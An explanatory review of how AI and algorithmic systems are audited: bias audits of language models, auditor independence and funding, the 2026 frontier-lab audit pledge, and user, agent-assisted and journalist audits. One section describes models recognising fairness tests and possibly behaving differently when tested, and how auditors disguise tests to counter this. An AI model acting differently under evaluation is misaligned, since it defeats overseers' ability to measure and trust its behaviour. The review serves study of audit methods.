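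Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that five models estimated salaries 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men than for women with the same work history, education and skills. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no demographic gap that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

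Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers signal identity. Keita and colleagues changed the wording as well as the name, adding words like "decisive" to male versions and "empathetic" to female versions. They tested these cues separately on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiter roles. The male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations, but a man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Much of the gap is therefore a response to wording that the researchers added. That wording may be realistic, since people do describe men and women differently, but responding to it isn't the same as penalising a woman's name.

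An auditor should also check that the model interprets the signals as she intended. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify each applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. The models in Keita and colleagues' study nearly always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but they identified the Native American versions only 48 per cent of the time and the white versions 8 per cent of the time.

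A version with no name is useful too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored a résumé lower when it had a name, whether male or female, than when it had none, while other models scored it higher. An auditor who compared only men with women could miss this.

The task given to a model can also change the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which two models favoured women when choosing between job candidates but assigned them lower salaries. It also tested 14 models on appeals for financial help. The models favoured minorities when rating appeals one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing appeals side by side.

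Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. Their hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but their lending and triage data were not. Candidates did gain about a tenth of a place from being listed first, roughly twice the largest demographic effect measured in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be chance. Their title suggests that the audit's design determines its result, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. An auditor should still shuffle the order of candidates.

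The choice of pass mark can reverse a finding. When GPT-3.5 rated the original Texas applications, Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants did, but white applicants received at least a 4 more often. These differences were imprecise, but an auditor who chose the pass mark after seeing the scores could have reported either result.

Several teams have tested how the prompt affects results. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. When they added details about the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Gaebler and colleagues found the same overall pattern after rephrasing their prompt,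 so the situation a prompt describes may matter more than its phrasing. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring emails in which the models' preference for white over Hispanic applicants depended on the prompt.

Vohra and Ravikiran almost reported a false effect of prompt wording. Rephrasing it seemed to reverse the racial gap, but their sample had attached Black and white names to different applications. When they compared the same applications, an apparent effect of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01.

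Gao and colleagues suggest that the results depend on the age of the model. GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model they tested, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. The researchers suggest that developers changed the later stages of training.

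Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. They asked it to rate full applications for teaching jobs, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on short profiles for entry-level jobs.

Some results may be mistakes. *FAIRE* (2025) reports average scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for résumés in ten occupations. The two models have different scores for the original résumés, but when male or female names are added, GPT-4o-mini's scores match GPT-4o's to two decimal places in every occupation. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it makes GPT-4o-mini appear to mark down nearly every résumé that has a name.

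These audits don't support any general claim about whether language models favour men or women, or one race over another. An employer who wants to know how its screening tool behaves needs a test of the tool's model, with the prompt, task and pass mark the employer uses.

### Systems that behave differently under test

A system may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Four applications that are identical except for the names are obviously a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, 89 per cent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The equal rankings may therefore just reflect the identical qualifications, rather than an attempt to hide a preference.

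One response is to disguise the test. The auditor gives each model sets of applications that differ in quality as well as in name, with each race appearing equally often on strong and weak applications. No single set looks like an audit, but a racial gap will show up in the average across many sets. Lukk used this design with appeals for help and asked models to divide $10,000 among the people in each set. The gap between racial groups was $121 in disguised tests and $36 in obvious ones. With Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, only 2 per cent of the models' open-ended answers described a test of fairness or bias.

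A test that finds no bias is more convincing if the auditor shows that the test could have detected it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their triage rankings and checked whether their analysis detected them. The analysis measured an artificial gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

Even a well-disguised test only imitates ordinary use, so an auditor should compare her results with records donated by real users where she can. These records show what the system did when nobody was testing it, although they can't isolate the cause. If sock puppets that linger on dieting videos receive more of them, and donated histories show the same pattern among real teenagers, the two findings make a much stronger case than either would alone. If the findings differ, the fake accounts may have been unrealistic or the platform may have treated them differently,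 and the auditor will probably need the company's own records to find out which.

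## Which organisations carry out audits, and how that shapes them

An auditor's employer largely determines whether she can get a company's records, and also influences which harm she looks for and whether anyone outside the company reads her report. An in-house auditor works in a separate team at the company that built or uses the system, and a contracted auditor works for a firm that the company hires. Outside auditors, who have no contract with the company, include academics, journalists, civil society groups and regulators. Law firms can be either contracted or outside auditors. The table shows the usual arrangements, most of which Birhane and colleagues describe in their survey of the field.

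| Auditor | Who picks the harm | Who pays | Access | Who can publish | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The company, often using its own principles | The company | Code, data and staff | The company | Managers decide whether to fix, delay or cancel the product |
| Contracted firm | The company, unless a law sets the scope | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company | The company decides, unless a law or settlement requires action |
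| Academics | The researchers | Universities and funders, sometimes technology companies | Usually outputs and public data | The researchers | Often no visible change |
| Journalists | Reporters, often after a tip | The newsroom, often with money from foundations and donors | Documents, interviews, and data that they scrape or users donate | The newsroom | Publicity, sometimes followed by lawsuits or official action |
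| Civil society groups | The group, usually on behalf of people at risk | Mostly donors and grants | Public records, interviews and tests of devices | The group | Campaigns and lawsuits |
| Law firms | The client | The client, unless the firm works for free | The client's documents, or evidence from legal action | Usually the client | Advice on compliance, or a court case |
| Regulators | The regulator, within its legal powers | Taxes or official fees | Records and interviews, which some regulators can demand | The regulator | Fines or orders, if it has the power |

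Organisations that do legal work can serve opposite sides. Luminos.Law, a law firm whose clients include some of America's largest technology companies, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Foxglove, a non-profit, takes up cases for content moderators, warehouse staff and gig workers. Government bodies also differ in their power to punish companies. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software, but can't punish a company whose product performs badly.

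### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues wanted to know which of these auditors have any impact. They found the 341 academic audits by reading papers from several smaller computing conferences and searching two larger collections by keyword. They had no comparable list for the six other fields they covered, so they picked prominent organisations, including two newsrooms, three law firms, three consultancies and six civil society groups, and read their reports and websites. They counted almost any documented effect as impact, from a fine or a redesigned product to press coverage of a neglected harm.

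Journalists had the best results. Investigations by ProPublica and the technology newsroom The Markup led to changes at large companies and inspired official action, including a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Their work also helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating donated livers.

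Civil society groups and campaigning lawyers often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Foxglove's cases helped reverse the algorithmic grading of British A-level exams and halt an algorithm the Home Office used to sort visa applications.

Academic audits seldom had a visible effect when they appeared. Few included demands for change, and only 14 per cent of the abstracts about products, models or algorithms contained the word "accountability". But Gender Shades led to better products, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used dataset, withdrew it after an audit.

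The effect of consultancies' audits was mostly unclear, partly because consultancies publish so little about them. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in its hiring assessments after O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited it, but only once a privacy group had also complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

In successful audits, the auditors tended to name a company, describe a specific harm and say what should change. Birhane and colleagues conclude that these choices matter more than who does the audit or whether it happens before or after launch. Journalists' success is consistent with that conclusion if they make these choices more often than other auditors.

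However, the comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of academic papers, many of them obscure, against a handful of the best-known organisations in other fields. The search also left out general science journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the health algorithm that predicted cost. Credit is hard to assign too, because academic audits had the most effect when reporters, activists or regulators took them up. The survey is good evidence that an audit needs someone to press for change, but weaker evidence that journalists are better at auditing than academics.

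### An in-house audit, step by step

An in-house team can act before a product hurts anyone. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for auditing a system before launch. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has promised to follow five principles, such as privacy and fairness. One of its two clients wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

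1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and the principles it has promised to follow. The auditors review the product's purpose against those principles and assess whom it might affect and how badly.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who is building what, interview the engineers and begin a failure mode and effects analysis. The dangers of the child abuse tool are obvious at this point. A false alarm could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.
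3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to gather the project's documents. These include a datasheet, which describes the training data, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail in the ways that worried them during mapping, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some groups of customers.
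5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and agree a plan with the engineers. The photo booth can go ahead if the team retrains the model on more varied faces and leaves the detector off unless customers choose to use it. The company may have to cancel the child abuse tool.

The auditors finish with a summary report and a file from which someone could later reconstruct the main decisions.

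This procedure gives in-house auditors a much closer look than outsiders usually get, because it includes training data, unfinished versions of the model and conversations with staff. But it doesn't specify which products a company should audit, or how close to equal the smile detector's accuracy must be across groups. Both clients are also invented, so the examples can't show that a real audit team could stop a launch its managers wanted. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that in-house auditors share the company's interests, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

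### The case for outside auditors

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Outsider Oversight* that lawmakers were relying too heavily on audits that companies run or commission themselves. In-house teams tend to look for problems that worry regulators and customers. A company that sells policing software, for example, will test whether the software suits the police, but the people the police watch may have other concerns.

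Staff who find something serious may not be able to tell anyone. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed members of an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

Outsiders can also notice what official testers overlook. NIST had tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences in accuracy between demographic groups. After Gender Shades, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

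Companies can obstruct auditors they haven't invited. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups. Outside auditors choose their own targets, so a company that attracts no attention may never face an audit.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10 industry leaders. They recommend that companies undergo compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclose the main findings for peer review, and tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. They also want auditors to involve the people most likely to suffer harm. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on the EU, similarly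 argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital alongside those that companies commission.

Compulsory audits would cover companies that journalists and academics ignore. But campaigners can't audit every company every year, so contracted firms would probably do much of the work, and somebody would have to choose and pay them.

### When the audited company pays

A company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. HireVue commissioned ORCAA's audit, set its scope and required readers of the report to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, which also sells hiring software, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit".

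Neither case proves that the auditors softened their conclusions. Raji and colleagues reviewed better evidence from other industries. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid stations that have failed them. Stations with more opportunity to sell owners other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed the limits. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

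The best-known failure is Enron, the American energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Enron paid the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen was afraid of losing such a lucrative client. An AI auditor who also advises companies on their safety controls could easily be in the same position.

Companies can influence auditors by controlling their access to information, as well as by paying them. One study of PwC's factory monitoring found that the accountancy firm's auditors missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An AI company could do the same, no matter who pays the auditor.

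Many industries accept the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Raji and colleagues compared ten American third-party audit schemes, in areas ranging from toys to nursing homes, and found this arrangement in six. All six require auditors to be accredited, but only two require them to rotate between clients.

### Ways to protect independence

Accreditation means that a professional body certifies auditors and can revoke their certification. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approves a food supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. There is some evidence that professional training improves audits. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections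 more accurate and consistent.

Even a competent auditor may want to please whoever pays her, and established firms could shape the rules for auditors to suit themselves. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital are already driving the field. Expensive qualifications could shut out journalists and community groups. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to government licensing because licensing reduces the supply of auditors, and studies of accountants and dentists mostly found that stricter licensing didn't improve their work.

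A regulator could instead assign an auditor to each company, to stop companies shopping around for a lenient one. But the regulator would need to know enough about AI to choose well, and many agencies are short of expertise. A newly assigned auditor would also need time to learn how the company's systems work. Some studies of auditor rotation focus on the knowledge lost when an auditor leaves. In another study, however, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over the audit, which suggests that a new partner can find errors the previous one missed.

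Under pooled funding, companies or the government pay into a central fund, which then pays the auditors, so auditors aren't paid directly by the companies they audit. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firms they inspected did. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so it can't show how much the change in payment alone improved accuracy. If companies still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still win more work from the fund. Someone would also have to set a fair fee, and careful companies might resent paying for long investigations of reckless ones.

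An oversight board could also inspect the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Auditors it inspects do better work than those it can't, and the inspections have driven some poor auditors out of the market. An AI equivalent could ban auditors from selling other services to their clients and punish those who broke the rules.

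Such a board would need agreed standards for a good AI audit. These barely exist, and overly detailed standards could encourage box-ticking. The wider regime could also be expensive. Public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the reporting rules in the law that created the PCAOB, more than a small AI start-up could afford.

Having a regulator assign auditors and paying them from a pooled fund work best together, because they remove the auditors' main reasons to please the company. Accreditation and an oversight board do more to catch incompetent or careless auditors. However, assignment and pooled funding would depend on a capable public body, and accreditation is probably easier to introduce quickly.

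### The pledge to audit the most capable models

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors without adopting any of these protections. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

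The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. As of 6 December, the pledges remained voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing.

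Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for their controls in place, and they set those standards themselves. In the meantime, an auditor could use state law or a company's published safety policy as a standard, but the pledge doesn't require this.

As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to audit them, agree a narrow scope and advertise the favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from the stricter rules she recommends, but the deadlines published since she wrote don't address these omissions.

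State laws may settle some of these questions. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, lets AI companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They think California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

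According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most capable models to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. The coalition, a campaign group that advised on the bill, also describes two new laws in California. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Depending on how the state defines an audit, that ban could affect academics and journalists as well as consultancies. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

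Some companies may offer more than the law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

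Critics interviewed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) say that embedding evaluators in a company could compromise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to struggle to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, predicts that commercial and political interests will influence what the company removes. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is hard to arrange from a distance. An embedded auditor would probably need a fixed term and an outside employer, so that she could risk making enemies at the company.

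Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies and work under standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for easier terms. They suggest a mandatory cooling-off period for anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor, though this could be difficult in such a small field. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

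The same proposal, led by the auditing institute AVERI, would also make auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. An auditor who examines only a company's flagship chatbot could correctly report that it is well controlled and never learn of an internal model with far greater permissions. AAL-3 requires even deeper checks, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

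Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 audits for all developers of the most capable models, and soon AAL-2 audits for the leading developers. They say the evaluation group METR carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Several of the proposal's many authors work at METR, so people who carry out these audits helped write the scale for grading them.

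The scale would still make the White House pledge easier to judge, because a company would have to say which level of audit it had bought. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. If they are right, no auditor the six companies hire by 31 December will be able to rule out deception by the company being audited.

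## Bringing in users, affected people and working professionals

An auditor can have a generous budget, full access and no ties to the company, and still not know that a community has reclaimed a word she reads as a slur. Users may know such things, and so may people who never touch a system but live with its decisions. Practitioners, such as nurses and reporters, know other things through their work. An auditor can give these people any of four roles. The table shows what each would involve in an audit of a shop's chatbot:

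| Role | Example | What the person controls | What others still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a problem | A customer sends a screenshot of a wrong answer | What the auditor hears about | Whether anyone investigates |
| Proposing what to test | Speakers of a dialect write the test questions | Which harms the audit could find | How to score the answers |
| Judging outputs | Customers mark each answer as helpful or condescending | The marks | The questions, the scoring guide and how to combine the marks |
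| Deciding what the findings mean | A panel of customers decides what error rate is acceptable | The verdict | Whether the company acts on it |

People who only report problems have the least power, because the auditor can ignore their reports. Those who judge outputs affect the result directly, but they can't reveal a harm that nobody tests for.

An audit's label doesn't reliably show who had which role. Lin and colleagues call their audit of system prompts "user-centric", but experts did the judging, and the team drew its eight areas from safety guidelines, regulations and expert review. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for evaluating language models, gives users more control. It starts from a community's own questions, and its central evidence includes what people wanted from the chatbot and whether they felt they got it.

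### Audits that users start themselves

Users sometimes investigate a system without any auditor asking them to. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 such cases and examines four closely. Typically somebody notices odd behaviour and tells others, and users then propose explanations and test them. Sometimes the company fixes the problem.

Unhappy Booking.com guests who chose the lowest option for every aspect of their hotel expected an overall score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave the hotel 2.5. Guests had no way to talk to one another on the site, so they experimented separately with different combinations of ratings and used their written reviews to warn readers about the scores. A researcher who had run into the problem as a customer then produced firmer evidence through a formal audit. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1 and let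 guests choose the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think the users' efforts probably contributed indirectly to the change.

Twitter users with no formal training in audit design worked together to rule out confounders when they tested the site's image cropping. In September 2020 a researcher, Colin Madland, posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only Madland. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Other users then made a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the color of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the result, so users switched the ties, and McConnell still appeared.

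Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it. After the publicity, the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. But few people joined a 2019 complaint that the same software had cropped out two women's heads, and the complaint had little effect.

The strength of the evidence doesn't explain which complaints spread. Small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They attracted a lot of publicity, but they never proved the bias and their many lawsuits failed. The Booking.com users demonstrated their case but got little attention. An auditor should therefore treat a viral complaint as a lead to test, and shouldn't dismiss a problem just because few people have complained about it.

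These cases do show that users can find harms that a company's own staff missed. Shen and colleagues also describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, then learned from users after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". But the researchers collected their 15 cases by starting with famous ones and searching news and social media for more. They would have missed most false alarms and most investigations that came to nothing, so the cases can't show how often users are right. At least five cases, including Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements, also began with a researcher, so part of the collection shows what researchers, rather than ordinary users, notice when they use a product.

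### Helping one person audit a whole system

A user who spots a few bad outputs can't easily tell whether they are typical, and few people have time to label thousands more. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a tool to solve this problem, and tested it on Perspective API, software that publishers such as *The New York Times* use to score how toxic a comment is.

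Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a tool that lets a participant audit Perspective's toxicity scores. The participant first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the boundary between toxic and acceptable. In about 30 seconds, the tool uses individual ratings from Perspective's training data to predict how she would rate every other comment in the dataset. She then chooses a topic, looks at comments where Perspective's score differs from her predicted rating, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

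Seventeen people without technical training used the tool. They found problems that experts had already identified in Perspective, and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted.

This is better evidence than a collection of famous cases, because Lam and colleagues could check the participants' findings against earlier expert audits. But they didn't compare the participants with experts who had the same tool and the same half-hour, so the tool may explain some of the participants' success. Another limitation is that most of each participant's "opinions" are predictions. If few of the people who rated the original comments shared a participant's background, the predictions are probably less accurate for her, and she should read the comments themselves before reporting a pattern.

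The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community at all. A clearer scoring guide would not settle this, because both sides understood the comments but wanted different rules. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Averaging everyone's ratings would hide that difference, so an auditor should report the groups separately and ask the developer to say whose view it has followed and why.

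### From individual reports to shared ones

Companies have also begun to organise audits by their users. In 2021 Twitter ran a "bias bounty", a contest to find harmful biases in its image-cropping software. However, *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes a wide gap between research on such methods and what companies do.

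In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the gap with a system for auditing text-to-image software. Users try different prompts, consider what might be harmful in the images and write a report. Other people can discuss the report and check whether they see the same problem. In a field study lasting several weeks, students using the system found subtle failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Industry practitioners thought they could act on the reports and were interested in using them in their own evaluations.

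Verification keeps the company from acting on one person's mistake, but it can also lead the company to dismiss a harm that few people recognise. Suppose a picture is insulting to a group that makes up 5 per cent of users, and only members of that group can tell. A panel of 20 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them. The auditor would need a panel of 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and that person could still be outvoted 58 to 1.

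A sampling plan can prevent this. Before recruiting anyone, the auditor lists the groups most likely to recognise the harm, sets a minimum number of people from each and decides to publish each group's verdict separately. A sample of students is convenient but unlikely to include many pensioners or benefit claimants. Even with a varied group of volunteers, the auditor still needs a systematic test to measure how common a harm is, because people who have experienced it may be keener to take part.

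More diverse participants should also think of different things to test. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues studied how users search for harmful behaviour and found that users' experiences and identities influenced what they looked for and recognised.

### Adding AI agents

People can try only a small fraction of the questions the public might ask a chatbot. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which AI agents help participants audit one. One agent suggests messages that might make the chatbot fail, another flags possible failures in its answers, and another drafts the report. The participant chooses which messages to send, confirms or rejects the flags and edits the draft. A further agent groups the finished reports for the company's staff, who decide which problems matter.

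In February 2026, 71 students on a university course looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first. The average share of attempts that succeeded was 14.2 per cent with the agents and 4.0 per cent without them, and the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. As a group, the students tried every kind of attack even without help, so the agents mainly widened the range of attacks each student tried.

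Twenty-four students said the agents' suggestions helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, but six said they copied the suggestions' style or felt constrained by them. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4 per cent in the session without help. The students may have learned from the suggestions, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

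The students did much less of the judging than the design intended. When the AI agent flagged an exchange, the students recorded the same type of failure as the agent 96 per cent of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They rated 43 per cent of exchanges as high or critical in severity when they had help, compared with 14 per cent when they didn't.

This makes the rise in successful attacks hard to interpret. The students decided whether an attack had succeeded, so the agents may have led them to better attacks or just persuaded them to count more answers as failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts grade the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. The students chose the same failure type as the agent in 264 exchanges but counted only 51 attacks as successful, so choosing the same label evidently didn't always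 mean agreeing that the chatbot had failed. The agents and the chatbot also all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they might share some blind spots.

An auditor who uses such agents should have participants record their own judgement before they see the agent's. The auditor should also keep both judgements when they differ, as Park and colleagues do in their dashboard for company staff. The dashboard also includes unsuccessful attacks, so a reader can see how many times people tried an attack before it worked. Four industry practitioners reviewed the system, and one of them said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The four wanted to rerun successful attacks after a fix and to check that the auditing agents themselves were up to date.

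Paying people by the hour is fairer than paying bounties, and it removes a reason to exaggerate. The Eticas Foundation, an algorithmic-auditing non-profit, objects that end-user audits and bounties shift most of the burden of auditing onto others. Bounties make this worse by paying only for success. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 35 of the 71 students had no successful attacks with or without help, so a bounty would have paid about half of them nothing for the same time and effort.

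The work can be distressing even when it is paid, because participants may have to read abusive answers and sometimes invent the abusive requests that produce them. An auditor can warn people about the content, let them skip topics without losing pay, keep sessions short and offer support afterwards. She should be especially careful with people she recruited because they had already suffered the harm she is testing for.

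### Journalists as judges of the news

For some systems, the auditor needs people with professional knowledge. A chatbot's summary of an election dispute may read well but attribute a claim to the wrong newspaper, and a reporter who covers the dispute is more likely than a typical reader to notice the error.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, conducted the study with the BBC and other members. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant distinguished opinion from fact.

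The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Thirty-one per cent had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that 81 per cent of answers had a problem if minor ones are included.

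Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. Most of the difference came from sourcing. In the full EBU and BBC report, 72 per cent of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with under 25 per cent for every other assistant. The overall rate of 45 per cent therefore describes individual assistants poorly, and a reader choosing between them needs the separate figures.

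The journalists who marked the answers also had a conflict of interest. AI assistants compete with broadcasters for audiences, and the broadcasters used the results to press regulators to act. Publishers also have a particular reason to care about sourcing, since a wrong attribution can damage their reputation. That doesn't mean the journalists marked unfairly, and sourcing errors matter to readers too. An auditor could reduce the risk of bias by hiding which assistant wrote each answer and having journalists from outside the participating organisations re-mark a sample.

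The journalists' work also led to a standard for later audits. The EBU and BBC published a toolkit that describes a good answer to a news question and lists ways assistants fail, including sounding over-confident and refusing to answer legitimate questions. The broadcasters had moved from judging answers to defining good ones, which gave them more influence over future results.

It is harder to tell whether the assistants are improving. A February 2025 BBC study found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers, compared with 37 per cent in the BBC's part of the later study. The two rounds aren't directly comparable, so some of the apparent improvement could come from changes in the method. All of these figures describe models from 2025. The broadcasters wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account of the project by the German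 broadcaster DW. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in its call for rules on AI companies (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

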